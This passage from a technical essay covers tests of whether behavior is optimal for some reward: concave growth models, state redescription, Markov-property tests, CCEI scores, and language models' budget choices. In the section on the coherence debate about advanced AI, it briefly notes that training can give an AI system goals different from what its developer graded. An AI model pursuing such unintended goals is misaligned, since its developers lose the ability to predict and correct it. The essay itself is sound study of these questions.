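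The two conditions must then share a solution. In one example, discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 solve the first condition, and 0.07 and 0.90 solve the second, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But when Abbring and Daljord add sampling error to the choice frequencies, the solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for one condition and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The two low values are now the closest match, although the true discount factor is 0.90. Requiring an exact match would mean rejecting a true model, so a test has to allow for sampling error.

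### Concave payoffs

In economic models of growth, the state is usually a quantity, such as a firm's capital. Suppose a farmer starts each year with a herd of size x, on a scale from 0 for the smallest workable herd to 1 for the largest, and chooses next year's size, y. The payoff u(x,y) depends on both sizes. The farmer's policy is a function f that gives next year's size, y = f(x). In the earlier sections' terms, u is an action-dependent reward, and choosing an action means choosing the next state.

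As in the second section, a payoff that penalizes departures from f, such as −(y − f(x))², makes f strictly optimal. Economists rule out most payoffs of this kind by requiring u to be concave, which expresses the idea of diminishing returns. Concavity means that a plan halfway between two others has a payoff at least as high as the average of their payoffs. The payoff −(y − f(x))² is concave only if f is a straight line.

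Concavity still excludes very little if the observer doesn't know how patient the farmer is. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice-differentiable policy is optimal for some concave problem if the discount factor is small enough. One way to build the payoff starts from the second section's formula, with a fine of half the squared departure from f:

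u(x,y) = V(x) − γV(y) − ½(y − f(x))².

This makes f strictly optimal whatever V is, so we can choose V to make the payoff concave. Let V(x) = ½f(x)² − ½Cx², where C is a constant. Expanding the square gives

u(x,y) = y f(x) − ½y² − ½Cx² − γV(y).

A large C makes u curve downward steeply enough in x to outweigh the curvature of f. The last term curves upward in y, but its effect is small if γ is small.

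For example, the policy could be the logistic map, f(x) = 4x(1 − x). A farmer who follows it expands a small herd, turns a herd of 1/2 into one of 1 and cuts a herd of 1 to 0. The policy is chaotic, so herds that start at almost the same size soon follow quite different paths. With C = 32, the payoff above is concave for every discount factor up to 1/80.

### A link between curvature today and tomorrow

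With a better choice of V, the farmer can be more patient. Mitra and Sorger (1999), in *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization*, derive conditions that the policy and the value function must satisfy together. They obtain a complete characterization if the agent can also throw goods away and is never worse off with more.

When V is smooth, their central inequality is

V(x) + V′(x)(y − x) − V(y) ≥ γ [V(f(x)) + V′(f(x))(f(y) − f(x)) − V(f(y))].

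Since V is concave, its graph lies below each of its tangent lines. The left-hand side is how far V lies below its tangent at x, measured at y. The right-hand side is γ times the corresponding gap one year later, between the sizes that farmers starting from x and y will have chosen. So the gap can't grow by more than a factor of 1/γ in a year.

This is because u must be concave too. Since f(x) is the best choice from x, the tangent plane to u at (x, f(x)) has slope V′(x) in the direction of this year's herd and −γV′(f(x)) in the direction of next year's. A farmer who starts from y and moves to f(y) gets a payoff of V(y) − γV(f(y)), which can't lie above this plane. Writing that out and rearranging gives the inequality.

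Conversely, suppose V and f satisfy the inequality for all x and y, and V is strictly concave with a finite slope everywhere. We can then define a payoff whose value at every point is the height of the lowest of these tangent planes. This payoff is concave, makes f strictly optimal, and has V as its value function. Afriat's utility function in the previous section is also the smallest of several linear functions.

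The inequality gives a simple test of how patient the farmer could be. If V(x) = −x², the gap between V and its tangent is just (y − x)², so the inequality becomes

(y − x)² ≥ γ (f(y) − f(x))².

Suppose the policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that it never magnifies the distance between two herd sizes by more than a factor of L. The inequality then holds whenever γ is at most 1/L². Sorger (2008), in *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems*, states this as a general result, which implies that every Lipschitz policy is optimal for some concave problem. Adding a large enough multiple of x to V makes a larger herd more valuable without changing any of the gaps.

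### The logistic map

The slope of the logistic map is never steeper than 4, so the map is optimal for some concave payoff at every discount factor up to 1/16, five times the limit from the first construction.

If the curvature of V is finite, the discount factor γ can't exceed 1/16. A herd of size 0 stays at 0, while a herd of tiny size d grows to about 4d. The gap between V and its tangent at 0 is roughly proportional to the square of the herd size, so it grows about 16-fold. The inequality allows the gap to grow by a factor of at most 1/γ, so 1/γ must be at least 16.

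Sorger proves a general limit on the discount factor for policies and value functions that are smooth enough. If small differences between paths grow on average by a factor of e^λ per period, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the discount factor can be at most e^(−2λ). The exponent can vary from path to path. On a typical path of the logistic map, small differences double each period on average, so the discount factor can be at most 1/4. The path that stays at 0 gives a stricter limit of 1/16.

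Another bound uses topological entropy, which measures how quickly the number of paths distinguishable with imprecise instruments grows over time. If the entropy is κ, the discount factor can't exceed e^(−κ). Sorger lowers this limit to e^(−2κ) when the curvature of V is bounded. For the logistic map, κ is log 2, so the two limits are 1/2 and 1/4.

A farmer with a yearly discount factor of 1/16 would be absurdly impatient. But if each period lasts 30 years, a discount factor of 1/16 per period corresponds to about 0.91 a year, which is plausible. To reject chaotic behavior, an observer therefore has to know how long a period lasts as well as how patient the agent is.

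### Cycles of three years

A herd that goes from low to middle to high and back to low repeats every three years. The exact limit on the discount factor for such cycles is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model* (Deng, Khan and Mitra, 2020) credits this result to Mitra and to Nishimura and Yano, who found it independently in 1996. Earlier work had placed the limit between 0.36 and 0.55.

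We can get this number from Mitra and Sorger's inequality. Suppose again that V(x) = −x², so the distance between two herds can grow by at most a factor of g = 1/√γ each year. Let a be the distance from low to middle and b the distance from middle to high. Consider two farmers who both follow the cycle, one starting at low and the other at middle. They are a apart in the first year. In the second they are at middle and high, b apart, and in the third at high and low, a + b apart. Therefore

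b ≤ ga and a + b ≤ gb.

Together these require g + 1 ≤ g², so g must be at least 1.618 (the golden ratio) and γ at most 1/g² = 0.382.

The same argument applies to any other smooth V if we measure the distance between x and y by the square root of (V′(x) − V′(y))(y − x). The distance from low to high is then at least the sum of the two shorter distances.

The limit is exact because some policy reaches it. If the three herd sizes are 0, 0.382 and 1, and f is linear between the points of the cycle, then its slope is 1.618 between the first two sizes and −1.618 between the last two, and 1/1.618² is 0.382.

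Two-year cycles put no such limit on the discount factor. The policy f(x) = 1 − x keeps the difference between any two herd sizes the same, so at every discount factor below 1 it is optimal for some concave payoff. Sorger shows that there is no general limit for any cycle whose length is a power of two, though a particular order of sizes can still impose one. If the herd grows three times in a four-year cycle and then drops back to its lowest size, the reasoning used for three-year cycles gives a limit of about 0.296.

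### What the observer is free to choose

These results let the observer choose V after seeing the policy, and then construct a payoff from V and f. If the observer can also choose the discount factor, concavity excludes almost nothing except policies with jumps, which are excluded because the optimal policy must be continuous. But an observer can't detect a jump from a finite record. If the farmer always makes the same choice at the same herd size, some Lipschitz function passes through every observed choice.

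When the discount factor is known, assuming a concave payoff restricts which behavior can be optimal. For a farmer with a discount factor of 0.9, a three-year cycle can't be optimal under any concave payoff. Assuming concavity can also let an observer infer a limit on the discount factor from behavior, which behavior alone couldn't reveal in the second section's model. A farmer who follows a three-year cycle must have a discount factor of at most 0.382.

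Afriat's shopper faces linear budgets, so requiring the utility function to be concave rules out no additional behavior. Concavity does restrict the farmer's behavior, because the same value function applies to the herd this year and next, so its curvature at one herd size limits its curvature at another.

The observer often gets to choose the constraints as well as the payoff and the discount factor. Mitra and Sorger ask whether a given policy solves some dynamic problem, where the problem includes the set of possible moves. Suppose an observer sees a farmer turn a herd of size x into one of size 2x − x² every year. If this is the largest herd the farm can support next year, a payoff equal to next year's herd explains the policy at every discount factor, because the farmer always chooses the largest herd available. Sorger gives a less obvious payoff for the same policy and constraint, with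 a discount factor of 1/6, under which the farmer would do better to choose a larger herd if one were possible.

Elsewhere in these tests, the observer knows the environment and can't invent such a limit. Fixing the technology can matter a great deal. Deng and colleagues study three-period cycles in one two-sector growth model, and their necessary and sufficient conditions also depend on labor productivity and the rate at which capital wears out. A discount factor low enough to explain behavior in some concave problem may therefore not explain it in the problem the agent actually faces.

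### Tastes that depend on the future

So far, an agent's value has been the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Kreps–Porteus preferences replace this sum with a more general function W(c, μ), where c is what a household consumes now and μ is the expected utility of its position next period. W must rise with both and be concave. A household with these preferences is time consistent, meaning it never wants to abandon a plan just because time has passed.

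Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, finds that if there is no uncertainty, no record of prices, incomes, purchases and savings could refute such preferences, even if it covers the household's whole life.

The first shopper in the previous section violated GARP by buying more fish when fish was expensive and more bread when bread was expensive. But if a household does this in different years, its prospects may differ each time, and under Kreps–Porteus preferences its taste for fish may depend on its prospects. It might, for example, like fish more when its prospects are good. We then never observe its preferences under the same conditions in any two years.

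Kubler's proof starts from a version of Afriat's inequalities with one term for current consumption and another for future utility. The observer can assign a different future utility to every date and make the consumption term as small as needed. The differences in future utility then satisfy all the inequalities, whatever the household bought.

Economists have looked in market data for evidence that people are time inconsistent, meaning that they give too much weight to immediate rewards and later regret it. Kubler points out that any market behavior this inconsistency could produce is also optimal for some Kreps–Porteus household, which is time consistent by definition. He adds in a footnote that experiments, and devices people use to commit themselves in advance, might be more informative.

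Uncertainty restores one restriction, but only on the last day of the household's planning horizon. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely that day. An asset that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.6, and one that pays 1 if it is sunny costs 0.4. The only consumption good always costs 1. A household that plans to consume more in the rain is making a mistake, because extra consumption would be worth more to it in the sun and would also cost less. Before the last day, a difference in the household's future prospects could justify the same choice. The test also requires the observer to know the household's beliefs. Otherwise, the household may have been certain of whatever weather then occurred.

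Kubler restores testability by assuming that W is weakly separable, with the form F(w(c), μ). The household then ranks each year's possible baskets by the same function w, whatever its future prospects. Its purchases must satisfy a strict version of GARP, which the shopper with the bread and fish violates. This version also requires the household to buy different baskets whenever prices differ.

Weak separability excludes nothing if there is only one good, because every household then agrees that more of it is better. With several goods, it allows exactly the same purchases as the ordinary sum w(c) + βμ, where β is a discount factor. The sum adds testable restrictions only if the observer also sees asset prices and the household's investments.

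Some of the earlier tests don't depend on adding up rewards. Suppose a heron's value in each state is W(s, μ), where W rises with the expected value μ of the next state and doesn't depend on the action. The heron still chooses the action with the highest μ, just as it would with a state-only reward. So within a single environment, the two models exclude the same policies.

The contradiction at the fork with shifting channels remains if we replace the sum with a function W that depends on the channel and rises with the value of the lake. The herons' choices ranked the trips, from best to worst, as right to B, left to A, right to A and left to B. The ranking of the two trips through the right channel implies that B has the higher value, but the ranking of the two through the left channel implies that A does.

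## Can a failed test be explained away by redescribing the states?

Kreps–Porteus preferences are hard to refute because a household's tastes may depend on its future. An agent's tastes may also depend on its past. The heron in the third section stayed on the north bank on Monday and crossed on Tuesday, and no reward on the two banks makes both choices strictly optimal. But if the state also includes everything the heron has done so far, Monday morning and Tuesday morning are different states, and a separate reward in each one explains what the heron did.

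Redescribing the states can always explain away a failed test, but it changes the hypothesis. In the new hypothesis, the reward is defined on something other than the two banks, and the hypothesis is useful only if it still rules out some behavior.

### Always flying in the same direction

Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" as a task that no Markov reward can express if the state is a position on a grid. Suppose an observer divides a marsh into a five-by-five grid of squares. Each day, every heron tries to move one square north, south, east or west, and stays put if the move would take it out of the marsh. Each heron picks a direction on its first day and keeps to it.

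If every heron starts from the middle square, a reward on position and action can explain these flights. The reward gives 1 for any move from the middle square and for any move directly away from it along its row or column, and 0 for everything else, so only herons that fly straight get 1 every day. Abel and colleagues' claim still holds here, but only because policies can differ on squares the herons never reach.

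The failure is more serious if herons start from every square and fly in every direction. The observer then sees all four moves on every square, so they must all be equally good and the reward must be trivial. Under that reward, a heron that picked a new direction at random each morning would do as well as one that flew straight.

If the state also includes the direction of the last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction, or for any move on the first day, makes flying straight strictly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a heron that never turns gets 10, while one that turns once, on the second day, gets 9.1. The new description has 125 states because each square can be paired with any of four last directions or with none. Herons could still fail this test if those heading north over the middle square sometimes turned east there and sometimes didn't, because the two moves would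 then have to be equally good.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general way to add limited memory. A reward machine moves between a finite number of nodes as the agent acts, and the reward depends on the current node as well as the state. Rewarding straight flight takes five nodes, one for each direction and one for the start. The first section's bonus for a third day in a row on the south bank takes four, which record whether the heron has just spent zero, one, two, or at least three consecutive days there. No reward machine can count all the heron's visits to the south bank, because that number has no upper limit.

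### How much memory is too much?

The number of states grows quickly as the description includes more history. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs, so a description that includes the current state and the three previous pairs has 10 × 40³ = 640,000 states. If a heron were equally likely to be in any of them, a year of daily observations would have only about a 10% chance of including a repeat. If no state repeats, the heron can't choose inconsistently, so an action-dependent reward always fits. A heron with regular habits would return to some of these states sooner. But if the state includes the whole history, the heron never returns to any state.

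We can measure how much a description of the states still rules out. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions on N occasions, and the description sorts these occasions into k states. There are 2ᴺ possible records of its choices. In 2ᵏ of them, the agent makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state, and only these can be strictly optimal under an action-dependent reward. For the heron's 20 mornings on the north bank, there are about a million possible records. If the state is just the bank, two of them pass. If it also includes whether the river is high or low, four pass. If it includes the heron's whole history, all of them pass.

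An agent often needs to remember much less than its full history. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that one extra number per objective is enough for an agent that combines several objectives with different discount factors.

Suppose two herons fish together every day. The reeds give the male a reward of 1, and the shallows give the female a reward of 3. The pair maximizes the sum of their discounted rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the male and 0.5 for the female. The shallows are worth 3 on the first day, 1.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third, while the reeds are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The pair therefore moves to the reeds on the third day and stays there. The pond hasn't changed, so no Markov reward on places and actions makes this switch strictly optimal. Some Markov reward does make it strictly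 optimal if the state also includes the current weight on the female's reward relative to the male's, which shrinks by a factor of 0.5/0.9 each day.

An observer can also try to infer what the agent remembers from its behavior. The method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts with many candidate reward machines that fit the behavior seen so far. It looks for two histories that half of the candidates assign to the same node and half to different nodes. If the agent behaves differently after the two histories, the candidates that assigned them to the same node are wrong. Ten such discoveries would reduce about a thousand candidates to one.

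### Does all behavior maximize some utility?

The same escape is central to a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that incoherent behavior wastes resources in ways that strong optimization should eliminate, so sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. Rohin Shah objected that any behavior maximizes the expected value of some utility function. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo mostly agrees with Shah but distinguishes utility over whole histories of the world from utility over snapshots of it.

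If utility depends on whole histories, no choices can be incoherent, because some utility function ranks the histories containing those choices above all others. Ngo's example is a traveler who, like the one in the fourth section, pays to travel in a circle through three cities. This traveler may prefer histories that include such trips.

If utility depends on snapshots, the traveler looks incoherent, but so do people with reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The world in a given year may contain no record of whether anyone read it in earlier years, in which case no snapshot shows whether the author succeeded.

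Ngo adds that the traveler never returns to quite the same state. They are older, they remember the trip, and they may be sunburned. If snapshots include such details, utility over snapshots can explain any choices too. Ngo accepts that we usually ignore small differences. For example, someone who refuses an ice cream and then accepts it a second later seems inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. But no coherence theorem says which differences an agent may care about. (Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions, but still stood by the essay's broad argument.)

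Shah's objection is correct for any deterministic policy. The proof uses the construction from the second section, with histories in place of states. So knowing only that an agent maximizes some utility doesn't let us predict what it will do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument "technically sound", but objects that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior.

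An agent that randomizes is an exception, since it must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. Nobody could detect randomizing from one heron's life, because no history occurs twice in it. But an experimenter can restart a computer program from the same point many times and see whether it always does the same thing.

The usual reply to Shah is that claims about coherence concern utility over something specific. For example, the toy coherence theorem assumes that the agent values only the final state. Such a claim can be false, so it is worth testing. But we also need a reason to think the agent cares only about the things specified, and Ngo points out that the coherence theorems don't provide one.

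The reason has to come from knowledge about the agent. A biologist knows that herons need fish to survive. A developer may have trained an AI system by grading only its final results. That would have discouraged pointless detours, which makes a utility over results more plausible, although training can produce goals that differ from what the developer graded. Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah and argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence pushes agents toward consistently making certain favored outcomes more likely. Even if that is right, an observer still needs to know which outcomes to include in the test.

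Both sides can be right, because they are mostly defending different claims. Some utility over histories fits the herons that fly straight, even though no reward on grid position makes their behavior strictly optimal. Failing the test for a reward on grid position doesn't make the herons irrational, because they may just like flying straight.

### Which redescriptions are legitimate?

An observer can propose any list of states, but the agent may not divide the world into those states. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for an agent, Bob. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, and the paper leaves open what happens if she doesn't know how Bob represents states. An observer may not know how the agent represents states either. The states should include whatever the agent responds to, which can't include differences it neither perceives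 nor remembers.

Suppose a dam upstream raises the river on some days. Over 20 mornings on the north bank, a heron crosses whenever the river is high and stays whenever it is low. An observer who recorded only the bank missed something the heron apparently responded to, so adding the water level to the state is legitimate.

The fit could still be a coincidence. If the heron had chosen at random with even odds each time, a two-valued variable picked in advance would have had a 1 in 262,144 chance of making the heron's choices consistent. The fit is strong evidence if the observer picked the variable that way, but if the observer searched through a million variables, about four should fit by luck. The observer can check by asking the dam's operator to raise the river on randomly chosen days. If the heron doesn't cross on those days, the water level was not the explanation.

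If the state includes the heron's whole history, the hypothesis that the heron is maximizing a Markov reward can't be tested. Tomorrow the history will be longer, so the heron will be in a new state. The hypothesis predicts nothing about what it will do there, and the observer can choose a reward that fits the heron's action after seeing it.

The state can also legitimately include what the agent knows. Ngo notes that an agent may leave a good state for a bad one and then return, just to learn something. For example, a heron might fly from lake A to see whether lake B has thawed, find that it hasn't, and fly back. If the state is only the lake, the heron seems to prefer each lake to the other. Adding the heron's knowledge to the state removes the conflict and gives a new prediction: a heron that can see the ice on lake B from lake A won't make the trip.

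A good redescription should also work in other environments. Skalse and Abate consider agents that are risk-averse about their total reward, such as one that prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Whether such an agent should gamble can depend on how much reward it already has. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the standard forms of risk aversion across all possible trajectories. A Markov reward can sometimes do so in a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state. But they point out that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would produce different behavior elsewhere. A heron's total catch so far is a better addition to the state, because it means the same thing on any river.

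### Testing whether the record is complete

An observer can check part of the state description without knowing the agent's reward. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) test whether the recorded states have the Markov property, meaning that earlier history doesn't help to predict the next state once the current state and action are known. A failure shows that the recorded states leave something out. The underlying process may still be Markov, as *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

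The test has four main steps:

1. Train a forward predictor, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train a backward predictor, which guesses the previous state and action from the current ones.
3. On data kept out of the training, multiply the errors of the two predictors and average the products.
4. Reject the Markov property if the average is too far from zero to be due to chance.

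For example, suppose a river rises for several days and then falls for several days, but the observer uses only today's level. When the river is rising, the forward predictor underestimates tomorrow's level and the backward predictor overestimates yesterday's. When the river is falling, both errors reverse. The product of the errors is negative in both cases, so its average isn't zero. Using yesterday's level as well would help, because it shows whether the river is rising or falling.

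Shi and colleagues repeat the calculation for different time gaps. They also use the predictors to estimate many randomly chosen functions of the state, because history may affect the spread of the next state without affecting its average. If the test rejects the Markov property, they combine the last two measurements into one state and test again, then the last three, and so on. If the test rejects every memory length they try, they conclude that the process has a hidden state.

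They first tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. Across 500 simulations, the test rejected memories of four hours or more at about its chosen false-alarm rate. It rejected shorter memories more often as the number of patients rose from 10 to 20.

Shi and colleagues then used eight weeks of hourly data from six real patients. The state consisted of blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. For memories of one, two, three and four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the Markov property holds. They concluded that four hours were enough. They also learned treatment policies with memories of one to ten hours, and the four-hour policy had the best estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour.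 But the eight-hour policy came close, at −54.85, and there were only six patients, so this is weak support for a four-hour memory.

The exact memory length is uncertain for other reasons too. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, reports p-values of 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for the same data from a newer test, introduced in *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023). These results again give four hours at the 5% significance level, but three hours or less at the 1% level, which Shi and colleagues used in 2020.

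Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024) point out in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* that the 2020 test can't detect every violation. They add that testing one history length after another doesn't reliably find the right one, however much data there is, because each test has a fixed chance of rejecting a correct description. Shi notes that the 2020 test sometimes gives too many false alarms.

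Shi and colleagues tested for hidden states with a standard puzzle where a tiger waits behind one of two doors. An agent can listen, but each sound points to the correct door only 70% of the time. For nearly every memory length from one to ten, the test rejected at the 10% significance level in well over half the simulations. When they added the tiger's location to the state, false alarms stayed close to the expected rate.

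No fixed number of recent sounds is enough, because older sounds remain informative. But the agent only needs to track the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right. If two more sounds have come from the left than from the right, for example, the odds that the tiger is on the left are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Adding this difference to the state restores the Markov property while the agent listens.

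### What the Markov test can't show about the reward

The Markov test detects missing information only if that information helps predict the next recorded state, so a state description can pass and still omit something the reward depends on. This happens with the herons that fly straight. A heron's position and next move fully determine where it will be tomorrow, so the grid has the Markov property. The direction of its last move affects only its reward, so the test can't detect that it is missing.

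A failed test doesn't show that the agent uses the missing information, either. Yesterday's water level may help predict tomorrow's even if the heron never notices it. In the diabetes study, the reward was the researchers' own measure of glucose control, so we can't infer from the results what the patients were trying to achieve.

The test also assumes that the agent's actions depend only on the current state, which is in doubt when its choices look inconsistent. Normally, an accurate backward predictor can make up for errors in the forward predictor. If the agent also acts on its history, this correction may fail, and the test may reject a description that has the Markov property.

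Hidden states may also help explain the behavior of AI systems. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) infers hidden "regimes" in reasoning models and tests whether their sequence is Markov. One test squares the matrix of one-step transition probabilities and compares the result with the observed two-step probabilities. The match was better than in shuffled data. In most runs of reasoning models, a second test also favored a model in which the next regime depends only on the current one. Ye and colleagues note that tests like the first can't fully establish the Markov property. Even if the regimes are Markov, it remains to be shown that a reward defined on them would explain what the models do.

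If the recorded states pass but the agent's choices still conflict, the observer can use the bonus test from the third section. For example, the observer could add a reward of 0.1 for flying east from the middle square. If the herons were indifferent between directions, they would then always fly east from there. A heron that gets a reward of 1 for repeating its last move would ignore the bonus and keep flying north. If the herons kept flying north despite the bonus, that would show they were never indifferent, so no reward on position and action alone can explain their flights, even one that allows ties.

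## What do tests on real data find, and how much does a pass mean?

The earlier sections mostly assumed that the observer knows the transition probabilities and exactly what the agent does in each state. With a finite record, the observer has to estimate both.

### Gaps, estimates and slips

Cao and colleagues estimate probabilities by counting. For example, they estimate the chance that a crossing from the north succeeds as the share of the heron's attempts from there that succeeded. Such estimates are sure to converge on the true probabilities only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

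An exact maximizer doesn't try every action in every state. A heron that always stays in the south never shows what would happen if it tried to leave, so the observer can't write down the inequality that compares the two actions. An entropy-regularized heron does try every action, but data on the rare ones accumulate slowly. If it tries to leave the south on 10% of days, 100 days there provide about 10 attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Missing states and actions make a test easier to pass, because the observer can't check the inequalities that involve them. Errors in the estimated probabilities can change the verdict in either direction, as explained in the fourth section.

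Occasional mistakes make a test harder to pass. Suppose herons at the fourth section's three forks always choose lake A over B and B over C. At the third fork, they choose A nine times out of ten and C once, perhaps because of fog. An exact test treats the one flight to C as a revealed preference, which completes a cycle, so every state-only reward that fits is trivial. It would be more sensible to conclude that the herons like A best and C least, and occasionally make a mistake. Justifying that conclusion requires a measure of how badly the behavior fails the test.

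### How large is a failure?

The measure economists use most is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. The index relaxes the usual definition of revealed preference with a number e between 0 and 1. Buying x_t now reveals a preference over y only if

p_t·y ≤ e (p_t·x_t).

Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and the CCEI is the highest e at which the remaining ones satisfy GARP. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound of such values.)

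The first shopper in the seventh section spent 5 on each of two bundles when the other would have cost 4. With e = 0.9, each purchase still reveals a strict preference, because 4 is less than 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Below 0.8, neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle. At exactly 0.8, both preferences are weak, which GARP allows, so the shopper's CCEI is 0.8.

According to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, this means that some utility function that rises with every good ranks each purchase at least as high as any bundle costing up to 80% as much. A shopper who spent 5 may still have missed better bundles that cost between 4 and 5.

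The CCEI depends on the comparison in a cycle that is easiest to remove. Suppose the other bundle would have cost 4 on the first occasion but only 1 on the second. The CCEI is still 0.8, because removing the first comparison breaks the cycle. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes an alternative, money pump indices, which measure how much a trader could extract from the shopper by buying each bundle at the prices that make it cheap and selling it to the shopper at the prices the shopper accepted. The trader earns 2 on sales of 10 in the original example and 5 in the new one. The drawback is that these indices can jump when the shopper's choices change only slightly.

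The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails. If the other bundle would have cost exactly 5 on one occasion and 4 on the other, even setting e to 0.999 removes the first comparison and breaks the cycle. Andrews proves that an experimenter can avoid this problem with probability one by drawing prices independently from continuous distributions. The proof assumes that shoppers spend their whole budget and that each choice depends only on that occasion's prices and income.

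### A similar measure for rewards

For rewards, an observer can loosen the optimality inequalities by letting the agent lose some value, then look for the smallest loss at which some reward fits the observed behavior.

Without a further condition, a trivial reward always makes this loss zero, and under any other reward the loss depends on the scale of the rewards. Requiring rewards to lie between −1 and 1 doesn't help, because a constant reward can meet that requirement. The CCEI avoids these problems because it measures the loss as a share of the budget and assumes that more is better.

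One way to normalize rewards is to compare the agent with one that picks every action at random. For a given reward, the agent's score is its lead over random behavior divided by the largest lead that any behavior could achieve. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. Trivial rewards have no score, since no behavior can beat random behavior under them. The observer can find the reward with the highest score by fixing the agent's lead at 1 and using linear programming to minimize the agent's loss.

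Suppose equal numbers of herons arrive at each of the three forks, and let a, b and c be the values of the lakes, with a at least b and b at least c. Adding up the three forks gives:

| Behavior | Lead over tossing a coin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better lake | a − c | 1 |
| The same, but choose C over A one time in ten | 0.9(a − c) | 0.9 |
| Choose A over B, B over C and C over A | 0 | 0 |

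No other ranking of the lakes gives the herons that make mistakes a higher score. Under the exact test, only trivial rewards could explain either these herons or the ones with cyclic preferences, but the two groups' scores are far apart. Under every state-only reward, herons with cyclic preferences do no better than herons that choose by tossing a coin.

The numbers depend on what we divide the loss by. If we instead divide it by the difference between the best and worst possible behavior, the loss is 5% for the herons that slip and 50% for those with cyclic preferences.

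### Would random behavior pass?

A high score means little if almost any behavior would get one. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking this by calculating how often a shopper who chooses at random would fail the test. This failure rate is the test's power against random choice.

Suppose a shopper has a budget of 5 on each of two trips and randomly picks what share to spend on bread, with the rest going to fish. Fish costs twice as much as bread on the first trip, and bread costs twice as much as fish on the second. The purchases violate GARP only if the shopper spends less than a third of the budget on the cheaper good both times. That happens one time in nine, so 89% of random shoppers pass. With ten purchases at each set of prices, only about 3% pass.

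The power of tests for rewards varies just as widely. In one environment, a stationary, deterministic policy picked at random always passes the test for an action-dependent reward. Over the four years at the fork with shifting channels, random choice passes the strict version of that test 37.5% of the time. If an agent chooses between every pair of options, random choices fit a single ranking 75% of the time with three options and 12% with five.

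For behavior over time, the observer also has to decide what counts as random. A heron that chooses at random every morning will soon act inconsistently on the same bank and fail almost any test. For testing whether choices in different states are consistent with each other, a better comparison is a heron that picks one action at random for each bank and then sticks to it.

A test can have high power against random choice and still fail to reject simple rules. A shopper who always spends half the budget on each of two goods, without looking at prices, has a CCEI of 1, because this rule maximizes the product of the two quantities. Similarly, the agents in the sixth section that never adapt pass the test for an action-dependent reward in any number of environments.

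### People

Few people exactly satisfy GARP when they face many budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, checked data from a portfolio experiment by Ahn and colleagues, in which 154 people each made choices from 50 budgets. Only 20 of them, or 13%, passed.

But the failures are usually small. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collects average CCEIs from earlier experiments with similar tasks. These averages range from 0.881 to 0.980 when people divide money between risky accounts, and from 0.860 to 0.967 when they divide it between themselves and someone else.

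A low pass rate can occur alongside a high average CCEI. Each additional budget gives a person another chance to contradict an earlier choice, so exact passes become rarer as an experiment gets longer. Even when only 13% of people pass over 50 budgets, their choices may still nearly maximize a utility function.

### Language models and budgets

In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 similar tasks involving risk, time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. Andrews adds that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

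Wang and colleagues repeated the tasks on risk and sharing with four newer models. In each simulation, a model divided 100 points between two accounts in 25 rounds with different exchange rates. They ran 100 simulations of each task per model, then varied the format. The average CCEIs for the risk task were:

| Model | One round at a time | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
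| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The sharing task gave a similar pattern. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 0.99 in every format, while Llama fell from 0.968 to 0.756 when it had to answer all 25 rounds at once. So the two larger models kept their high scores when the format changed, but the two small models didn't.

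Wang and colleagues also ran Bronars's check with 100 simulated agents that chose at random. The agents' CCEIs were significantly lower than those of all four models. This rules out random answers, but a model that split the points equally in every round would also score 1.000. To tell whether a model was responding to the exchange rates, we would need its allocations as well as its CCEI.

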